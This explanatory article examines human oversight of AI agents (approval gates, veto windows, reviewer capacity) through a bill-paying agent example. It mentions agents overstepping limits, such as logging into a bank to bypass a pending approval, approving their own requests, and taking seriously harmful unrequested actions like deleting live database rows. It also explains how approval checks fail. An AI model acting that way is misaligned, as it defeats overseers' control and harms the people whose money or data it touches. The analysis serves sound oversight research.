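# Human judgment in the operation of AI: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and scalable oversight, and where each fails

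## How people came to be placed in, on and above the loop

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people watching, checking, correcting or overruling what an AI system does. It became a practical problem as AI systems moved from advising to acting. Software that once suggested which invoice to pay, for example, can now pay it. Several arrangements are meant to keep people in charge. A person may approve each action beforehand, take the final decision on the system's advice, or watch the system run and stop it if something looks wrong. People may also set limits in advance, pass the checking to a second AI system, or judge the system's behaviour while the developer is still training it. Oversight during training includes scalable oversight, the supervision of AI whose work people cannot reliably evaluate unaided.

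Each of these arrangements raises the question of whether the system can act without anyone having judged that it should. Most have names built on the word "loop", and the names don't make the answer clear. Judgment here means a person or an appointed supervisor carefully deciding whether an action should happen. The overseer is whoever or whatever has the job of judging what the system does.

### Models, agents and tool calls

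An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the program on data. Most of today's assistants use large language models, which generate text in response to text. On its own, such a model can answer a question about whether to pay an invoice, but it cannot make the payment.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers or payment services. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. A tool call is a single request by an agent to do something outside the model, such as run a command or send a message. The developer gives the model a written list of tools and the format for requesting each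 one. When the model's output contains a request in that format, ordinary software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then generates another output, which may contain another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or something halts it.

A model's request and its execution are separate events. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish strictly between model output, agent decision and agent action, and they separate an agent's right to read data from its rights to use tools and to act. If a model writes a request to transfer €18,400, the surrounding software moves the money, and a programmer can make that software wait for a person first.

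### Training, operation and reward

During training, the developer changes the model's parameters. During operation, also called deployment, people use the model and its parameters normally stay fixed. A clerk who refuses a payment during operation stops that payment. Someone who gives a bad payment a low rating during training, usually a simulated one, doesn't stop a particular transfer but makes similar behaviour less likely wherever the finished model is used.

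The best-known way to turn such opinions into training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two outputs that the model generated for the same request and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a number, its reward. A common formula ties these numbers to the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that a rater prefers A is

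1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the odds are even, and if A's reward is higher by 2, raters should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model so that outputs with high reward become more probable. At this stage the reward model replaces the raters and scores many outputs that no person reads. Its scores predict human approval, which can differ from whether the work was right.

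Ordinary use can supply ratings too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove, and that these signals can go back into training.

### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a wholesaler gives an agent access to its shared files and its bank account. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with purchase orders, pays suppliers, files the paperwork and deletes duplicates. (*Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a guide on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, also uses company purchasing as its example of work for a long-running agent.) An invoice for €18,400 arrives, apparently from a regular supplier, with a new bank account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be impersonating it.

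The first human judgment that bears on this payment came months earlier, when raters at the developer compared samples of the model's behaviour. The finance director made the next by deciding to use an agent, choosing which folders it can open and perhaps limiting what it can spend.

On the Tuesday itself, an accounts clerk could be involved at several points. She may read the agent's plan before it starts work. She may approve or refuse the transfer request, with the software holding the money until she answers. In a more cautious set-up, the agent only recommends the transfer and she makes it herself. In a looser one, the software queues the transfer for an hour and sends it unless she objects, or sends it at once while she watches a log with a stop button beside it. The company could also use a second AI model instead of the clerk at any of these points.

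The auditor then reads the ledger at the end of the month. By then a wrongly deleted file may still be in a backup, but money that went to a fraudster has probably left the account. If the developer collects records of how customers use the agent, the clerk's click on Tuesday may also become training data for the next version.

### Pilots and plant operators

The loop was originally a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. A pilot who holds altitude by hand is part of the loop, reading the altimeter and moving the controls. An autopilot takes over that work, and the pilot instead picks the altitude, watches the instruments and steps in if necessary. Engineers call this supervisory control, and operators of refineries and power stations went through the same change. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025),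 from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), traces this history from mechanised production lines to AI systems that decide with minimal human involvement.

Control engineers used "supervision" for something close to what later writers call "on the loop". In the same tradition, "out of the loop" described the condition of operators who mostly watch, lose track of what the automation is doing, and then perform badly when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues connect this problem to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983: the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is to intervene. Aviation had settled the question of command by giving the pilot in command final authority over the flight, whoever or whatever is handling the controls.

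Aviation also uses the phrase more narrowly. In a human-in-the-loop simulation, real pilots or air traffic controllers work with simulated aircraft so engineers can see how people cope with a new procedure before it is used in real traffic.

### Authorizing a weapon

In the debate on autonomous weapons, the loop came to mean the sequence of selecting a target and firing on it, in which the person's job was to authorize force. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much people take part. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". An on-the-loop weapon selects and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction, so the term here describes a type of machine rather than an operator's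 state of mind.

Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited that they were in effect out-of-the-loop weapons. People who borrow the three labels tend to drop this qualification. Human Rights Watch cited a US Army lawyer, Major Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought a human override would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The scheme had no separate category for command. Human Rights Watch instead considered the commander as a candidate for blame after an unlawful killing, along with the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot, and found none of the four satisfactory.

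On 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and interpreted it as requiring, for the time being, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force.

### Labelling data

Machine learning researchers used "the loop" to mean the training cycle, in which the model makes predictions, people label or correct some of them, and the developer trains the model again on the result. The developer often chooses the examples that would help the model most, so a radiologist might mark tumours on the few hundred scans that are hardest for the model. People who rate outputs to train a reward model are also in the loop in this sense. People in this loop supply data but don't authorize anything, and they may never see the finished system at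 work. "On the loop" and "in command" have no settled meaning in this tradition, and taking people out of the loop would just mean training on something other than human labels, such as another model's ratings.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these lineages have now converged on the user of an AI agent. The clerk at the wholesaler, for example, has to catch the agent's mistakes, as a pilot would, and authorize its payments, as a weapons operator would authorize a strike, and her answers may train the agent's successor. She also has her own work to finish, which is why she is using the agent.

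### The European definitions of 2019

General AI policy took up the vocabulary on 8 April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, set up by the European Commission, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. A consultation on the first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The non-binding guidelines listed seven requirements, the first of which was human agency and oversight, and named human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve it.

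A footnote in the European Commission's policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines three terms. Human-in-the-loop is "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the Commission adds is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is the ability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor its operation. Human-in-command is the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it.

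In the 2012 weapons definitions, the power to override put a person on the loop. The Commission's 2019 footnote lists the ability to override a decision under human-in-command instead, and its entry for on-the-loop mentions only design and monitoring. The footnote has no entry for out-of-the-loop, although the Commission does say that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The expert group's text defines human-in-the-loop as the *capability for* human intervention in every decision cycle, while the Commission's footnote defines it as the intervention itself. A system that pauses for a person in each cycle fits both wordings, but one that merely lets a person step in fits only the expert group's. The causal definitions of in and on the loop depend on this difference between intervening and being able to intervene.

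### One phrase for different machinery

The vocabulary has not settled since. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use route planning in a car to show the range of arrangements that "human-in-the-loop" covers. The software may offer one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver, from where and when to travel to the number of stops. All three count as human-in-the-loop set-ups, although the driver has much less influence over the journey in the first than in the third.

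The timing of human input can differ just as much. Two suppliers of payment agents might both advertise a human in the loop. With the first supplier's product, every transfer waits until a clerk approves it. With the second's, transfers go out immediately, before a clerk can stop them, and on Fridays the clerk corrects the agent's bookkeeping categories so that the supplier can retrain the model. Both suppliers could cite Mitchell and colleagues, whose definition of human-in-the-loop includes people who make decisions and people who label data. Chiodo and colleagues would accept only the first, since they exclude human input during training from the term.

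### Agents in late 2026

Loose terms for human oversight did limited harm when an AI system produced one answer at a time, because a person usually had to read the answer and act on it. Agents can now act without waiting for a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Systems of several agents already ran for hours.

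The number of actions an AI takes between human contacts has risen along with the time between them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, and finds that each human prompt sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. If the wholesaler's agent needs even ten tool calls per invoice and 200 invoices arrive in a day, a clerk who approves every call must make 2,000 decisions, which take more than eight hours at fifteen seconds each.

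Agents also need less help than they did. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, though they fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Other developers are building for tasks that last days or weeks.

Some of the newest products start work without a human prompt. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that are inactive most of the time and start when a timer fires or an event arrives, such as a message from another program. The agent works for a while without direct supervision, saves a record of what happened and becomes inactive again. Developers have to build several parts around the agent, including permissions. If the wholesaler's agent worked this way, the supplier's invoice could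 arrive at three in the morning and start the work, and the request to transfer €18,400 would come up while the clerk was asleep.

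## What it means for judgment to be a precondition for action

If nobody answers at three in the morning, the software may hold the €18,400 transfer from the wholesaler's account until the clerk arrives, or it may send the money because she raised no objection. Liu (2026) argues in *LERA* that human judgment governs such a system only if the transfer has to wait, and that current systems generally don't make it wait.

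### The case against acting by default

The argument runs as follows.

1. Judgment settles whether an action should happen at all. It differs from optimization, which looks for a better way to reach a goal, and from execution, which carries a decision out.
2. Judgment governs a system only if it comes before execution and the system has no way round it. Someone who steps in halfway, or corrects the result, influences the action but doesn't determine whether it may occur.
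3. The usual ways of involving people fail one or both conditions. Most human-in-the-loop systems can still execute without the person's judgment. Approval workflows depend on staff following a procedure, and under urgency or at large scale staff may skip an approval, downgrade it or record it afterwards. Emergency stops work only once execution has begun.
4. So present-day systems act by default, and human judgment supplements or corrects what they do.

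Liu calls this condition default-execute. The alternative is default-block, in which the system cannot act until a judgment permits it, much as current cannot flow until someone closes a circuit breaker. (LERA is the name of an architecture that would put a lock of this kind between judgment and execution.)

The second premise is partly a decision about how to use "govern". An operator who halts a chemical reaction before the vessel bursts has prevented an accident, even if the reaction started without her. But she did not decide whether it should start, which is the narrower matter Liu cares about.

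The third premise is a factual claim with thin support. For the statement about most human-in-the-loop systems, Liu cites a 1992 book on telerobotics and does not count actual products. Claude Code's default mode is one counterexample, and according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI also prompts the user before every action in its restricted mode. The worry about bypassing is better supported. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes five permission levels in Claude Code, ranging from a prompt before every dangerous action to no gates.

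### Gates and switches

Much of the dispute over human-in-the-loop is about what the term means. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define it by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of that process can effectively produce an output without the person's contribution. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run produces an output, but in some possible run that person's intervention prevents, modifies or overrides the output or the process itself.

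They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The word "effectively" deals with routine sign-offs. If a transfer takes effect only after a clerk endorses it, her endorsement is a gate, however mechanical it has become. If the transfer would have gone out anyway, her decision to let it pass makes no causal difference to it, even if she was watching closely and would have stopped a bad one.

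On these definitions, a system that can act without its human is not human-in-the-loop. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, already used the term this way, for an application that cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation. Liu's criticism therefore applies to products that are called human-in-the-loop but don't meet the definition. No one disputes that an emergency stop button is a switch.

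Engineers have long ranked automation on a ten-level scale by how much the machine does alone, and the difference between a gate and a switch falls in the middle of that scale. The version below follows the FAA's *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, with a column added to show what happens if the user does not respond.

| Level | What the system does | If the user is silent |
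|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts autonomously | It acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if its own criteria call for it | It acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user on request | It acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | It acts |
| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto, then acts | It acts |
| 5 | Acts if the user approves | It waits |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Nothing happens |
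| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, because the machine needs a person's approval to act at level 5 but acts unless a person stops it at level 6. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, puts its critical boundary in the same place. Below the boundary, a person approves each action, while above it the machine acts by itself within limits that a person set beforehand, and someone can veto or halt it. The FAA is more cautious and recommends that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation go no further than level 4, where it suggests a preferred option.

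### What a yes or no contributes

Chiodo and colleagues analyse the same subject mathematically and reach a different conclusion about the simplest gate. They use the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve in principle. An oracle machine is an idealised program that follows fixed rules but can pause, query an outside source called the oracle, and continue with whatever answer it receives. In their version, the developer builds the machine and the human is the oracle. The only requirement is that the developer can't supply the human's answers in advance, so the answers need not be correct or even consistent.

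Chiodo and colleagues sort arrangements by how many *real queries* they contain. A real query is a point where the computation can branch on the answer and the branches don't all have the same set of possible outputs. Other questions are empty, because the machine doesn't use the answer or reaches the same result whatever the answer is.

With no real queries, the arrangement is *trivial monitoring*. The machine's output depends only on its input, and the person can only halt it. The agent at the wholesaler would prepare the transfer, and the clerk would accept it or stop it. *Endpoint action* has exactly one real query, whose answer is the final output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction. The agent might find both the supplier's old account number and the new one, and leave the clerk to pick. *Involved interaction* has more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and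 corresponds to a Turing reduction. The agent might ask whether anyone has phoned the supplier, then ask another question that depends on the reply.

When a clerk's sign-off is mandatory and she can only approve or refuse, Baum and Laux count her as in the loop, because no money moves without her. Chiodo and colleagues count the same set-up as trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop. In their formalism, a refusal halts the machine with no output, and a halt doesn't count as one of the outcomes that make a query real. Approval leads to the only possible output, so the clerk adds nothing to the computation.

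This classification depends on incidental details of the software. Suppose a programmer changes the software so that a refusal sends the supplier a rejection notice. Yes and no now lead to different outputs, so the click becomes a real query and the arrangement moves up to endpoint action, although the clerk's power over the €18,400 has not changed. The formalism also does not distinguish input that the machine requested from input that a person volunteered. A compulsory approval and a stop button beside a running log can therefore fall into the same class, even though the first halts the process when nobody is there to respond and the second lets it continue.

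The causal definitions are therefore the better guide to whether a system can act without anyone's judgment. The oracle machines measure how far a person shapes what gets done, which also matters. A clerk with two buttons can block a payment to the wrong account but can't redirect it to the right one. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to halt a crucial safety role.

### Four tests

Four tests follow from this material. They apply to a particular kind of action, since one system may treat different actions differently.

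*Necessity* is the causal condition that the action does not happen without the judgment. A veto window does not meet this condition, because the action goes ahead if the person says nothing.

*Priority in time* means that the judgment is complete before the action takes effect. The length of the delay doesn't matter. Baum and Laux point out that if an organisation releases decisions only after a periodic batch review, the reviewer can still intervene before any of them takes effect. By contrast, a month-end sign-off on the wholesaler's ledger is a precondition for closing the books but not for paying the supplier, who was paid weeks earlier.

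*Resistance to bypass* concerns whether an agent can get around the gate. The causal definition of human-in-the-loop applies to one process, and the agent may have access to another. If the bank password sits in a shared folder, the agent could log in to the bank's website and pay from there while the approval software is still waiting. The agent might also approve its own request. To allow for this, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) counts every request for human approval as executed in its headline figures on how well its controls work, on the conservative assumption that with no human present the same agent would grant it. Somebody usually has an administrator's password, so few gates are impossible to bypass, and this test is a matter of degree.

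*Discernment* is the degree to which the overseer approves good actions and withholds approval from bad ones. Liu deliberately sets this aside as a question about the quality of judgment rather than its authority.

### A gate that always opens

Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, *g* the probability that the clerk approves a good request, and *b* the probability that she approves a bad one. A simple measure of her discernment is *g* − *b*. It equals 1 if she never errs and 0 if her answer has nothing to do with the request. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved request is bad is

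*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

If she approves everything, *g* and *b* are both 1 and the formula reduces to *p*. An approved payment is then as likely to be fraudulent as one nobody looked at. The table compares three clerks who each receive 2,000 requests, 20 of them bad, using approval rates invented for illustration.

| Clerk | *g* | *b* | *g* − *b* | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Bad share of approvals |
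|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 18 | 198 | 1% |
| Checks each request | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 4 | about 40 | 0.2% |

The approvals of the clerk who refuses at random carry no more information than those of the clerk who approves everything, although her 200 refusals would make her look diligent in a monthly report. In decision theory, the value of a signal is how much it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally, a definition that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies to AI advice. By that definition, a click that is always "yes" has a value of zero.

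Yet the gate that always opens passes the other three tests. No payment goes out without the click, the click comes first, and there may be no way to bypass it. The gate would also satisfy both of Liu's conditions if a click counted as a judgment, but it shouldn't, because Liu defines judgment as a qualitative determination that is sensitive to context. Software can check only that an approval arrived, not whether anyone considered the matter first. Baum and Laux accept that under their own scheme, a person who must approve every decision and rubber-stamps them all is in the loop but isn't an overseer.

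People can also rubber-stamp by following a fixed rule. Chiodo and colleagues discuss banks that received credit scores from the German company SCHUFA and made the final lending decisions. If a bank accepts every applicant above a threshold and rejects everyone below it, it will often say no, but each outcome depends only on the score and the lender adds no judgment.

A clerk who has approved every request may still be checking them. If 1 per cent of requests are bad, a run of 50 has a 60 per cent chance of containing no bad ones, and a careful clerk would rightly approve them all. For a run of 500 the chance is below 1 per cent, so 500 straight approvals are hard to explain this way. To estimate *b* directly, someone has to know which requests were bad, for instance by planting a few.

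### What discernment requires of a person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that human oversight is effective at reducing risk if and only if the overseer meets four conditions to a degree that suits the context.

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
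- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and what would avert them.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping their attention on the job.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to the interests of users and others.

Either a gate or a switch can supply causal power, so this account doesn't require human judgment to be necessary for action. An overseer may be effective even if the system acts by default, and making the system always wait doesn't guarantee effective oversight. The remaining conditions must hold for the clerk's *b* to fall much below her *g*. She needs to see that the account number is new and have a way to check it, such as a phone number for the supplier that didn't come from the invoice. She also has to be alert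 when the request arrives and care more about preventing a fraudulent payment than about clearing the queue.

Organisations can undermine these conditions without changing the software. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the strongest candidates, duties that may conflict. Accountability can backfire too, because an overseer who must file a report to override the system may let a doubtful output stand if they expect to struggle with the explanation. Seeing the machine's answer first can also anchor a person's judgment, which is why *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires approvers to form their view before they see the recommendation.

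Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also warn that overseers introduce errors when they override correct outputs. The most demanding form of effective oversight therefore requires them to intervene on bad outputs and leave good ones alone. In the table above, the clerk who refuses at random stops two bad payments but also holds up 198 good ones.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the wholesaler's software asks for approval and treats ten minutes of silence as a yes. Even if the screen says "approval required", this is a veto window and fails the necessity test. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* does the opposite: an unanswered request becomes a denial after a fixed time, and the log doesn't attribute that denial to any individual. If the careful clerk from the table is away from her desk for 30 per cent of requests, assumed approval lets through 44 per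 cent of bad payments and assumed denial 14 per cent. However, assumed denial also blocks or delays 31 per cent of good payments, compared with about 1 per cent under assumed approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, suggests that after a timeout the agent should notify the user again, abort gracefully or "proceed with safe default". The last option keeps approval a precondition for payment only if the developer's default is to leave the money where it is.

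One approval may also cover a hundred actions. If the clerk sees a fixed list of a hundred payments and the software can execute only those, each payment has passed a gate, and the weak point is the clerk's ability to tell good payments from bad. If 1 per cent of payments are fraudulent, about 63 per cent of such lists contain at least one, so a clerk who can only accept or reject the whole list must either refuse most lists or knowingly accept some fraud. The handbook's example of batching groups only five file writes.

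If she instead approves the instruction "pay this month's invoices" before the agent has opened them, her approval is necessary for the job to start, but nobody has judged the payment of €18,400 to a new account. She has only set limits on that payment in advance. Some products make this distinction less clear by tying approval to the type of tool instead of the literal command, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports of ChatGPT Actions and others. Approving smaller units doesn't always help, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A clerk could approve reading a customer file, then writing a summary, then sending an email, without ever considering whether customer data should leave the company.

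In the third case, from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence. No single label fits the whole car, so the four tests apply to individual actions.

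Braking also shows that failing the necessity test isn't always a defect. A car that waited for permission to brake would hit the pedestrian. Liu accepts delay to keep people in charge of irreversible actions, which is reasonable for a bank transfer. But accepting delay assumes that doing nothing is safe. When waiting causes the irreversible harm, default-block can be the more dangerous design.

### Structural failure, and whether fatigue is one

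A structural failure results from where judgment is placed in the system and would occur even with a diligent, well-informed overseer. The test is whether it would still happen if the best available clerk replaced the current one and nothing else changed. If the software assumes approval after ten minutes and the request arrives at three in the morning, the payment still goes out. If the clerk approved the month's invoices in advance, she still doesn't see the new account number. But if the number was on her screen and she missed it, the failure was one of attention, because a better clerk would have caught it.

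It is harder to say whether fatigue is a fault in the person or in the job. There is good evidence that it doesn't come from picking the wrong people. The FAA reports that the ability to monitor declines over time in experts as well as novices, sometimes within 20 minutes in the laboratory, and attributes this to the mental effort of watching, not to boredom. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, found that practice alone doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The FAA had been more hopeful about training, at least for new users. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person can't help losing focus. If every available human would fail in a job, the fault seems to be in the job.

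Fatigue should be kept separate because it has different remedies. The FAA recommends no more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a time, with periods of manual control in between. Shorter shifts and fewer distractions may also help a tired clerk. None of these remedies moves the gate or changes what a veto window does while she is asleep, so a definition that covered both problems would hide which remedy is needed. This section therefore treats fatigue as a failure of attention, though a predictable one, and the employer who designed the job may deserve more of the blame than the clerk.

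Overload is a separate problem, because even someone who never tired would face it. If a proper check takes two minutes, the wholesaler's 2,000 daily tool calls need almost 67 hours of work, so the clerk must approve most of them without a proper check or let the queue grow. This failure comes from putting a gate at every tool call. If the only gate were at each of the 200 daily payments, the checks would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, which one person could manage, though perhaps not attentively to the end.

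## Human-in-the-loop: approving each action before it happens

The approval prompt is the simplest way to keep a person in an agent's loop. For the wholesaler's transfer of €18,400, the steps are:

1. The model generates a request to send €18,400 to a particular account.
2. The software around the model compares the request with its permission rules. Some actions, such as opening an invoice, may go ahead without approval.
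3. If the transfer needs approval, the software stops the agent and shows the request to the clerk.
4. The clerk allows or denies it.
5. If she allows it, the software makes the transfer and gives the model the result. If she denies it, the software passes the denial to the model instead, and the agent continues from there.

A denial covers only the request on the screen. The agent might next propose two transfers of €9,200, and the clerk would have to deny those as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that software let users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

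These prompts are usually found in coding agents, but they also suit office work. In one arm of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants allowed or denied each action of an assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip. Programming frameworks supply the pause ready-made, so it is easy to build. Turan (2026) points out in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that the frameworks don't supply a policy on which actions to stop, and that developers usually decide this by intuition.

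On paper, the prompt passes the necessity test, but whether anyone has judged the transfer depends on what the clerk does before she clicks.

### What users say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee felt that careful approval defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

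In the same survey, 76.6 per cent of people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. If they did this reliably, skimming would do little harm, because they would skim requests such as file reads and still check deletions carefully.

A second survey is less reassuring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64 per cent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely as the rest to often approve at least one type without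 close review (61 per cent against 67 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance). Reviewing the code carefully doesn't make up for careless approvals, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven action types. These are correlations, and some developers may have known about an incident because they caused one, but it still seems doubtful that another warning would change much.

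### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

The 97 per cent figure proves little by itself, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic accepts. The company planted a bad request to find out how often people approve such requests.

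It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous would have run even if the tester had approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

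In the notation of the three clerks, the testers' probability of approving a bad request, *b*, was about 0.86. Anthropic does not report *g*, their probability of approving a good one. If *g* matched the 97 per cent approval rate among ordinary users, the testers' discernment, *g* − *b*, was about 0.11 overall and about 0.02 after 50 prompts, not far above the 0 of the clerk who refuses at random. If 1 per cent of requests were bad, review at the overall rates would reduce the bad share of approved requests from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

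The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue would explain only the smaller part of the failure. Even early in their sessions, testers let about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands through, so keeping them as alert as they were at the start would not prevent most of the failures. Testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test could do any harm. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

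The artificial setting could bias the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer might check more carefully when a command would delete her own database. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and a developer with a deadline has more reason to hurry than a paid tester.

Anthropic also sells the alternative, an automated reviewer that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company published these figures to explain why the reviewer would replace manual approval as the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. This commercial interest is a good reason to be cautious about the exact numbers, but manual approval would look dependable only if its true rate were several times higher than 13.6 per cent.

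Records of real work offer some support. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The rate in ordinary use must be lower, because these sessions were selected for looking suspicious. Some of the actions may also have run without a prompt because the user had set a standing permission rule.

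### More requests than anyone can read

Apart from fatigue, a gate needs enough reviewers to keep up with the requests. Their number is

*N* = *λt* / 3600,

where *λ* is the number of gated actions per hour and *t* is the number of seconds a proper check takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents generate 2,000 gated actions an hour and each check takes 30 seconds. That makes 60,000 seconds of checking, or 16.7 hours of work in every hour, so the company needs 17 people who never pause. If they can spend only 70 per cent of their time on checks, it needs 24. A single reviewer would have 1.8 seconds per action.

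One person who spends 30 seconds on each request clears 120 an hour and falls behind by 1,880. Nothing goes through without approval, but the agents mostly wait. A company that bought them to save time will be tempted to let her review requests more quickly.

Anthropic's internal AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Reviewing all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time staff.

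*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this condition oversight saturation and recommends a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. If requests exceed the limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This gives up speed to protect the quality of judgment, and few companies will want to do that for every file an agent opens.

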